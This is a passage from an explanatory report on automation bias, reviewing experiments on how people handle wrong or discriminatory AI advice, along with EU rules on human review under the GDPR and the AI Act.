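The pattern did not appear among the civil servants in the third experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the participants were also different. Civil servants may always have been less prone to selective adherence than the earlier participants, or better at hiding it from researchers. The earlier finding could also have been due to chance. Repeating the experiment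 with civil servants in a country without such a scandal would help show whether the scandal explains the result.

Other studies offer some support for selective adherence. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which lay people followed an algorithm more closely when it gave a Black defendant a high risk of reoffending or a white defendant a low one. Friso Selten and colleagues reported in 2023 that frontline officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. But relying more on advice that matches one's own assessment of a case may be quite reasonable, and it differs from relying on advice that matches a stereotype.

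### Recommendations that favoured men and Germans

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested professionals by giving them openly discriminatory advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

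The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done many sums or repaid a lot. One group chose without advice, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

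The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Without advice, they favoured women over equally qualified men. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The warning did not prevent any of this, although *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports more success with warnings in a simulated medical task.

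Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. EU Policy Lab (2024) summarised the result by saying that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

Weak influence can still matter if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose professionals choose between a man and a woman in 100 pairs, and without advice they choose the woman 53 times. If the AI changes six of those decisions, all in favour of men, they choose the man 53 times and the woman 47, though most of their decisions would still look independent of the AI.

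Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, based partly on the finding that participants followed the AI more when it shared their preferences. But in their own analysis, the professionals' stated preferences for certain types of applicant affected their choices equally strongly with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. A simpler explanation is that a banker who prefers men will often agree with an AI that prefers men, even without looking at it, so this agreement isn't good evidence of selective adherence.

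The generic AI's advice was unfair rather than inaccurate. It appeared to predict the applicants' performance slightly better than the fair AI, and most professionals would have earned more money by following either AI than they did with their own choices. The experiment therefore tested whether people would reject unfair but profitable advice. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

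### Judging before or after the AI

Agudo and colleagues planted plain factual errors and tested whether reviewers are better at resisting them if they have to judge the case themselves first. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read about three crimes, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI then rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

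Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or modified the AI's verdict. In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's wrong verdict were correct, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

This large difference did not last. Only 43% of the people who had judged first answered correctly after they saw the wrong verdict. The table shows what both groups did when they had to confirm or modify the verdict.

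| Response to the wrong verdict | Saw the AI first (76 people) | Judged first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 15 (20%) | 10 (14%) |
| Chose "medium" probability | 35 (46%) | 32 (43%) |
| Followed the witnesses | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |

The differences between the two groups in this table could be due to chance. Overall, people accepted only 17% of the wrong scores, and Agudo and colleagues report finding no excessive compliance. But this rate leaves out much of the harm, because it doesn't count the many people who moved to "medium", apparently unsure whether to believe the AI or the witnesses. A judge deciding on bail or a caseworker deciding whether to stop a payment may not have a "medium" option, and the experiment can't show what these people would have chosen without one.

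A second experiment with 260 people used nine cases, three with a wrong AI verdict. The researchers removed the more ambiguous witness statements and asked participants for their personal judgment of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had already seen the wrong verdict gave an average of 28, and those who had not gave 18. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 71 and 80 respectively. The wrong verdict shifted judgments by about 10 points but did not usually persuade people of the opposite.

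Again, judging first did not improve the final answers. When they could see the AI's verdict, only 31% of the people who had judged first and 30% of the others gave the correct answer in all three cases where the AI was wrong. In the six cases where the AI was right, seeing its verdict first made no clear difference, although it had seemed to help in the first experiment.

Other research is more favourable to judging first. Agudo and colleagues cite another 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people identifying the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal followed wrong AI advice less often if they had answered first. Neither group found that judging first eliminated the problem. An office that adopts this approach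 should probably record the first judgment, so that if a caseworker clears a claimant and changes the decision after seeing a flag, a supervisor can ask what new evidence the flag provided. Agudo and colleagues also suggest using the AI as a second opinion and having another person examine any disagreement.

### Adjusting the wrong forecasts

Reviewers can also make many changes without correcting the errors that matter. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each teenager, such as family background and favourite subject, and a forecast from either a statistical model or another person. The human and statistical forecasts were almost identical.

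The researchers used real forecasts in this experiment rather than planting errors. They knew the real results, so they could see which forecasts were wrong. They required 108 participants to accept the forecasts unchanged and let the other 184 adjust them.

The people who could adjust the forecasts did so 63% of the time, so they were not just approving whatever they saw. But their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for the people who could not adjust them. They adjusted 60% of the worst forecasts, those off by at least 26 points, and 64% of the rest. The changes they made to the worst forecasts were also smaller.

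Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake", but the task gave the monitors little chance to succeed. Suppose the model predicts that a girl will rank at the 50th percentile, which is typical for teenagers with her profile, but she actually ranked at the 85th. The participant has only the nine facts that the model used, none of which shows that she did better than expected. Unlike the screeners in Allegheny County, who had a phone call about the family, these participants had no independent evidence.

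Following such a forecast is therefore not automation bias as defined earlier. Sele and Chugunova use the term for a different result. Participants adjusted human and statistical forecasts equally often, but when they adjusted them, they changed the human ones by about 0.9 points more. The difference is small, and adjustments made predictions slightly worse on average, so changing the model's forecasts less was not obviously a mistake.

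### When a correction takes more work

Overriding a score usually takes more effort than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, the labelling experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how much this extra effort matters. They showed each of 2,784 online workers in the United States 10 tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and the worker had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some wrong.

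Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect. The others also had to find the right figure in the table and type it in. That small extra task made them accept more of the wrong figures but also reject fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%.

This is possible because accuracy combines both kinds of mistake. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, which had four wrong figures and three right ones. Suppose the extra work makes people accept an additional 4% of the wrong figures but reject 10% fewer of the right ones, both in percentage points. The change in accuracy is then:

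(3 × 10 − 4 × 4) ÷ 7 = 2 percentage points

If only one figure in 10 were wrong, the same changes in behaviour would raise accuracy by 8.6 points. A welfare office that required a written reason for every override might see a similar improvement even as more honest claimants lost their benefits because of wrong flags.

The extra work had a modest effect. After the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics, it still reduced the number of corrections but no longer clearly affected accuracy. Typing a number is also a small burden compared with persuading a supervisor.

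Offering workers a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10% did not improve their performance, perhaps because the bonus was too small or because they were already doing their best. Workers who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

Workers caught 82% of the figures with a misspelling or a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. No group extracted the figures unaided, so it is hard to say how many of the uncaught errors workers would have made without the AI's suggestion. Many workers may not have understood the rules.

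### Comparing the designs

The six sets of experiments answer different questions, so their results can't be averaged into a single rate of automation bias.

| Experiments | Advice that reviewers should have questioned | Main comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Prediction that conflicted with other evidence | Same prediction from a human expert | Extra deference to an algorithm |
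| Goulas and colleagues | Mark that was too harsh or too lenient | Same mark from a human | Extra deference to AI |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Recommendation that favoured men and Germans | Fair AI or no AI | Influence of discriminatory advice |
| Agudo and colleagues | Verdict that contradicted the witnesses | Judgment before seeing the verdict | Mistakes caused by wrong AI advice |
| Sele and Chugunova | Forecast that missed by a lot | Forecasts with smaller errors, or no power to adjust | Whether adjustments correct errors |
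| Beck and colleagues | Wrong figure from a table | Less work to reject a figure | Effect of effort on corrections |

Agudo and colleagues come closest to measuring automation bias in the original sense. Their participants had clear evidence against the AI's verdict, and those who judged before seeing it provide a baseline without AI. Workers in the emissions experiment also had contrary evidence, but that experiment had no such baseline. The Dutch and Greek experiments are better tests of whether a machine has more authority than a human adviser.

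These experiments often include an unusually high share of errors. The AI was wrong in a third of the cases in Agudo's experiments and in more than half of the emissions tables that counted towards the results. All the marks the Greek teachers reviewed were wrong. If such frequent errors make reviewers suspicious, these experiments will underestimate how often reviewers accept wrong scores from software that is usually right.

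The emissions experiment partly tests this. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of the workers and all right for the others, but the two groups did not differ meaningfully in how they handled the next seven. Reviewers do not seem to become suspicious that quickly, at least when nobody tells them which figures were wrong. No participant in these experiments reviewed hundreds of cases over several months, so the experiments provide little evidence about the complacency that might develop in a real job.

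Real systems can also make frequent errors, as Michigan's fraud findings showed. The bigger difference between the experiments and real casework may be how visible the errors are. Agudo's participants read several witness statements that all contradicted the AI, whereas a caseworker reviewing a wrong flag may have only a file with a missing bank statement.

Low stakes make the results harder to apply to offices, where reviewers might accept wrong scores more or less often. An online worker who accepts a wrong emissions figure harms nobody, whereas a caseworker who knows that a family could lose its income may check more carefully. But a caseworker may fear blame for overriding a flag that turns out to be right. The Joint Research Centre's participants had relevant professional experience, but they were choosing strangers for a few euros, with no manager to question their decisions.

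Overriding the AI was also easier in Agudo's experiments than it is in Catalan prisons, whose RisCanvi software the experiments imitated. Participants could change the AI's verdict with a couple of clicks. A Catalan official who changes a real RisCanvi rating needs a different person to validate the change, which may help explain why officials so rarely disagree with the software.

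## What reviewers know about AI and how hard the task is

The Greek teachers who deferred most to an AI's harsh marks were also the most comfortable with technology, which casts doubt on the idea that teaching staff about AI will stop them from accepting its errors. Experiments with aircraft, medical cases and job applicants suggest that general knowledge of AI offers uncertain protection. The evidence is somewhat better for skill at the task and for information about how reliable a particular piece of advice is.

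### An experiment with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. The countries included the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants did not have to predict anyone's behaviour, and their mistakes harmed nobody, so the results may not apply to a court or a welfare office.

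Participants first did five practice rounds, in which they learned after each answer whether they were right. In each of the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft, and then usually saw advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. They could keep their answer or change it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or as still being tested. In about one round in nine, participants saw no advice and their first answer stood.

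Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, barely better than guessing between two options. Many therefore had little skill of their own to check the advice against.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted their first answer in only about half of those rounds. If nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, participants changed their answers about 46% of the time when the adviser disagreed.

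### Measuring knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected the response to AI advice to depend on what people knew about AI. They combined three measures into an index from 0 to 1:

AI background = ⅕ knowledge + ⅖ familiarity + ⅖ experience

Knowledge was a score on two quiz questions, which appear with a follow-up study in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In one, people had to pick out true statements about AI, such as that machine learning is a type of AI. In the other, they had to identify the types of AI, and the correct answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, three ways of training a model. Familiarity depended on whether people had heard of AI, followed news about it or studied it. Experience covered programming and the use of products such as translation websites, including whether people realised that these products use AI.

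Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions completely right, so the researchers gave knowledge half the weight of the other two measures. A person could therefore get a fairly high score by programming and following the news. The quiz also had little to do with how AI goes wrong. A caseworker in Michigan could have answered both questions correctly without knowing that the software averaged people's wages over a quarter.

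### The curve and its far end

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, those who knew a little would trust it too much, and those who knew a lot would recognise its limits. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The results followed the predicted pattern. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after AI advice.

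| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The 16% for the overall index seems to be an extrapolation. In the published regression, the index changes the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the odds) by this amount:

1.289 × index − 1.547 × index²

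If the chance is 20% at an index of 0, the formula gives about 19% at 0.86 and 16% at 1. No participant scored above 0.86, so the people who knew most about AI behaved much like those who knew least.

The formula also puts the peak at an index of about 0.42, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them, more background in AI went with more switching. In the averages without statistical controls, switching peaks earlier, near the mean score of 0.22. The data support a rise followed by a fall, but they don't show clearly how much a person must know about AI before the fall begins.

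Like the switch fraction, this measure counts changes to right and wrong answers together. A participant who knows a lot about AI and seldom switches may be good at rejecting wrong advice or may be stubborn. Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence for the first explanation. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from around 50% at low levels of AI background to nearly 70% at high levels. Few participants had high AI background scores, though, and those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they paid attention.

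Knowing little about a system does not always make people distrust it. Caseworkers in Douglas County knew little about their tool and rarely followed its scores, but they decided before they saw the scores.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main analysis covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

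The results table gives the rate of following wrong advice as 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public. These seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The table lists 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 expected from 702 people with five easier rounds each and a four in nine chance of AI advice. The researchers' regression used only rounds with wrong advice, and its estimates are about twice as high.

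| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in the results table | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changes to a wrong answer that the AI advised | 143 | 20 |
| Changes as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Even the last row only partly measures wrong-score acceptance, because it counts only people who changed their answer. For example, it leaves out a participant who wrongly called an aircraft friendly and kept that answer when the AI gave the same one. This probably happened more often among the public, who got 52% of the practice rounds right, than among the cadets, who got 77% right.

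Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. But if the advice was right in half of the public's 1,592 rounds, the 718 rejections in the table would mean that people turned down 90% of correct advice, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes rounds in which people were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

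The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, and the difference was statistically significant, but the reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, which now weighted its three parts equally, compared with 0.25 for the public. About 14% of the cadets answered both quiz questions correctly. But when the regression compared people within the same group, AI background had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice. The regression tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that the cadets' knowledge of AI protected them from following wrong advice.

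The two groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time people had more experience of AI tools. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but willingness to take an AI's advice might. Only 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The cadets all attended one American institution, and most were men and most were studying science or engineering. Most importantly, the researchers measured how much people knew about AI but did not assign anyone to learn more, so they acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

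The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the young civilians. Paying attention to testing is sensible in real life, but it didn't help here because the advice was wrong half the time under either description.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All of them had much more substantial training, having completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for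 three of the cases, but only for half of the physicians.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the originals. They put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where they saw the same recommendations, the gap of 11.6 percentage points in reasoning implies a gap of about 23 points on the other three. Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted it.

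The AI training course did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it included no untrained physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with 60 participants, also recruited only physicians with AI training. The comparison group in the first trial saw correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap between the groups may come from the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors.

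A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of more specific information. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of three other language models' ratings. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

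Both groups had AI training, so the improvement came from the added information. But the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together. The traffic light works as a second opinion. It can draw attention to a doubtful recommendation, but physicians might check a wrong recommendation less carefully if the light is green.

An AI course might also encourage reviewers to check sources, but this habit can mislead them too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer came with a source that seemed to support it, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such a source. But when the model's advice was wrong,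 physicians who had been right kept their answers only 35% of the time with such a source, compared with 92% without one. The sources may not explain all of these differences, because the researchers did not assign them at random, and questions on which a wrong answer can come with a plausible source may be harder.

None of these trials compared general AI training with training on one system's faults. A welfare office could compare them by randomly giving some caseworkers a general course, others a page about known errors in its software, and the rest nothing. All would then review old files with planted errors. The page would probably help more than the course with the errors it described. But it could cover only faults that someone had already found, and in Allegheny County the screeners did not know that the database queries were failing. General training might prompt people to look for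 faults that nobody has described, although the physicians' results give limited reason to expect this.

### Warnings and instructions

Warnings cost much less than a course. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested them in three experiments for *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified images of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. A supposed AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong for 10, all with a 60–40 split between the colours. Anyone who had passed the practice rounds could see the right answer with a little care.

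In the first experiment, each of 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, some participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the images the AI got wrong.

| Information about errors | With it | Without it | No AI advice |
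|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" (first experiment) | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| "80% correct" (first experiment) | 20% | 29% | not tested |
| General warning (second experiment) | about 17% | about 30% | not tested |
| General warning (third experiment) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the risk of error is better than stating the rate of success. Their first experiment only partly supports this. Students who read "20% wrong" did better than those who read nothing, and the difference was clear in the second half of the AI-assisted images. But the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance.

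In the third experiment, the same general warning that had seemed to work well in the second made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. People without the AI made few mistakes on the same images, so most of the errors in the other groups came from following its advice. The warning may have been easy to forget because it appeared on screen only once, before 60 decisions.

Knowing the AI's approximate error rate was not enough to stop people from following its wrong advice either. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and both informed groups guessed less accurately. Yet the uninformed students had followed more of the wrong advice than either informed group.

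The warning in the third experiment may have had a delayed benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the kind of images it had got wrong, compared with 6% of people who had never had its help. People who had read the warning misclassified 15%, which was not clearly different from the 6%. The unwarned participants had apparently learned the AI's mistake. In a real office, learning the AI's mistakes would gradually weaken the independent judgment that protected families in Allegheny County.

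The content of a warning may also matter. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose between job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. One group received only general information about the system, another learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. Only the group that learned about possible errors checked the information more thoroughly.

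Participants who checked more tended to select more suitable applicants. This is a correlation, and careful people may both check more and choose better. The participants who learned about errors also rated their own decisions more highly, but being more confident doesn't mean they chose better.

Reading that one is responsible is very different from having to explain a decision to a supervisor, so the result for responsibility does not show that accountability is useless. The result does resemble Skitka's finding that an instruction to check made no difference, while a lesson on automation bias helped somewhat.

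### Skill at the task

Professional experience only partly helps people resist wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

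| Experience of radiologists | Correct ratings when AI was right | Correct ratings when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. A hospital that checked its staff only while the software was working well could easily conclude that experience no longer mattered.

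The table does not show how the radiologists would have done without the suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused. The conditions were also unusual, since nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. Still, there is a large gap between the groups, which differ in their knowledge of mammograms rather than of AI.

The aircraft experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. But people who are better at the task have good reason to change fewer answers, and this comparison again mixes right and wrong advice.

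### Harder images and less time

The last five of the ten rounds in the aircraft experiment were harder than the first five. In these harder rounds, participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after advice from an AI, and about 4.1 points more often after advice from a human analyst. Difficulty therefore seems to make people rely more on advice in general, not on AI in particular. Because the harder rounds always came second, tiredness or growing familiarity with the advisers could also have contributed to the increase.

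Relying more on advice in a hard case can be reasonable. In the harder rounds, one feature that participants needed to identify the aircraft was completely hidden, so they could not fully check the advice, and following it was therefore not automation bias. A caseworker with an almost empty file is in a similar position.

Reviewers under time pressure have the evidence but less opportunity to examine it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology specialists, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The specialists estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each session, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

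The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one type of DNA test requires. Suppose the true figure is 35% and a specialist first estimates 30%, which is correct by this standard. The AI then mistakenly suggests 15%, and the specialist settles on 20%, which is incorrect.

This happened in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%. The rate was the same with and without the countdown (19 of 280 in each case). The AI also led specialists to correct 29 wrong assessments. By this measure it did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average distance between the estimates and the true percentages.

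The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the specialist had been wrong from the start, so the rate at which specialists gave in to wrong advice must be higher. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows how much the denominator can matter. In that trial, pathologists harmfully adopted an AI error in 12 of 5,264 assessments, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those assessments, so the pathologists adopted 10% of its errors.

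Some of the 38 reversals might also have happened without the AI. Pathologists often disagree about how many tumour cells an image contains, and a specialist who estimates 26% one day may well estimate 24% two weeks later. No group repeated the task unaided, so Rosbach and colleagues cannot subtract these chance reversals.

Time pressure made specialists rely more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced specialists relied on it less. When the AI's estimate led specialists to change a correct assessment, their new estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, the difference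 could be due to chance.

The identical rates do not show that time pressure is harmless either, because a sizeable difference could go undetected in so few cases. A countdown also differs from the pressure of a busy workplace, which Rosbach and colleagues point out usually comes from the number of cases. The specialists had to look at every image, even if only for 10 seconds, while a caseworker with a long queue of flags can accept one without opening the file.

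## European law on human review

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone, so a caseworker who accepts flags without opening the files can create a legal problem for the office. The EU's AI Act will also require that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Neither law limits how many wrong scores a reviewer may accept.

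### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

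The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), made it harder for organisations to avoid these rules by having an employee make the final decision. A lender had turned down a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

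The Court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if others "draw strongly" on it when they decide whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

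After the judgment, a national law can still authorise credit scoring with suitable safeguards. The ruling also depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If loan officers treated the same score as one consideration among several, it might not count as a decision and so might fall under different legal rules.

The German court's finding is similar to a measure of how often loan officers agreed with low scores, so it does not show whether they checked the files. The Court did not examine what lenders would have decided without the score.

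SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, whereas a welfare office that runs its own software can't claim that someone else holds the explanation. The Court's argument about a gap in protection therefore applies less directly to the office, and the main question is whether the office's own decision was based solely on automated processing. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises organisations to treat a system as automated whenever staff rely heavily on its recommendations, but does not offer this as a legal interpretation.

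The EDPS calls police in Durham, England, a classic case of automation bias because they frequently followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. But frequent agreement with the tool does not by itself show that they relied heavily on it. Police work on criminal cases also falls under a separate EU directive rather than the GDPR.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act places its oversight duties on organisations, not on individual reviewers. The provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, such as a welfare office, assigns those people. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable reviewers to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stop it.

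Under the AI Act, reviewers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, because awareness doesn't ensure that someone will reject a wrong score. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors.

Reviewers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". Spanish police can raise a VioGén score but not lower it. If VioGén counts as a high-risk AI system, that restriction seems hard to reconcile with Article 14. The interior ministry could reply that the Act requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that lowering a victim's score is dangerous.

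Letting staff override an algorithm does little good if their managers discourage them from doing so. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the classification, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

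Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face captured on camera. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption could cover searches like the one that led police to Angela Lipps. Where the rule applies, it does not explicitly require the second person to use evidence other than the photographs.

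### Competence and AI literacy after the Digital Omnibus

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The online guide *EU AI Act human oversight* interprets competence as the ability to evaluate the output and authority as the power to overrule it without asking permission. On that strict reading, the Catalan prison officials who need a colleague to validate any change to a RisCanvi rating would lack full authority. A second opinion can catch bad overrides, but requiring one only for overrides makes accepting a wrong rating easier than correcting it.

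The broader duty on AI literacy covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An office that offers a suitable course might therefore comply even if some caseworkers still misunderstand the scores.

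Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. The change may not reduce protection much, since there is only weak evidence that general knowledge of AI helps people reject wrong advice. The separate requirement to train people who oversee high-risk systems matters more, but does not apply yet.

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The dates below come from the official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

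| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Revised AI literacy duty | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as welfare and employment | 2 December 2027 |
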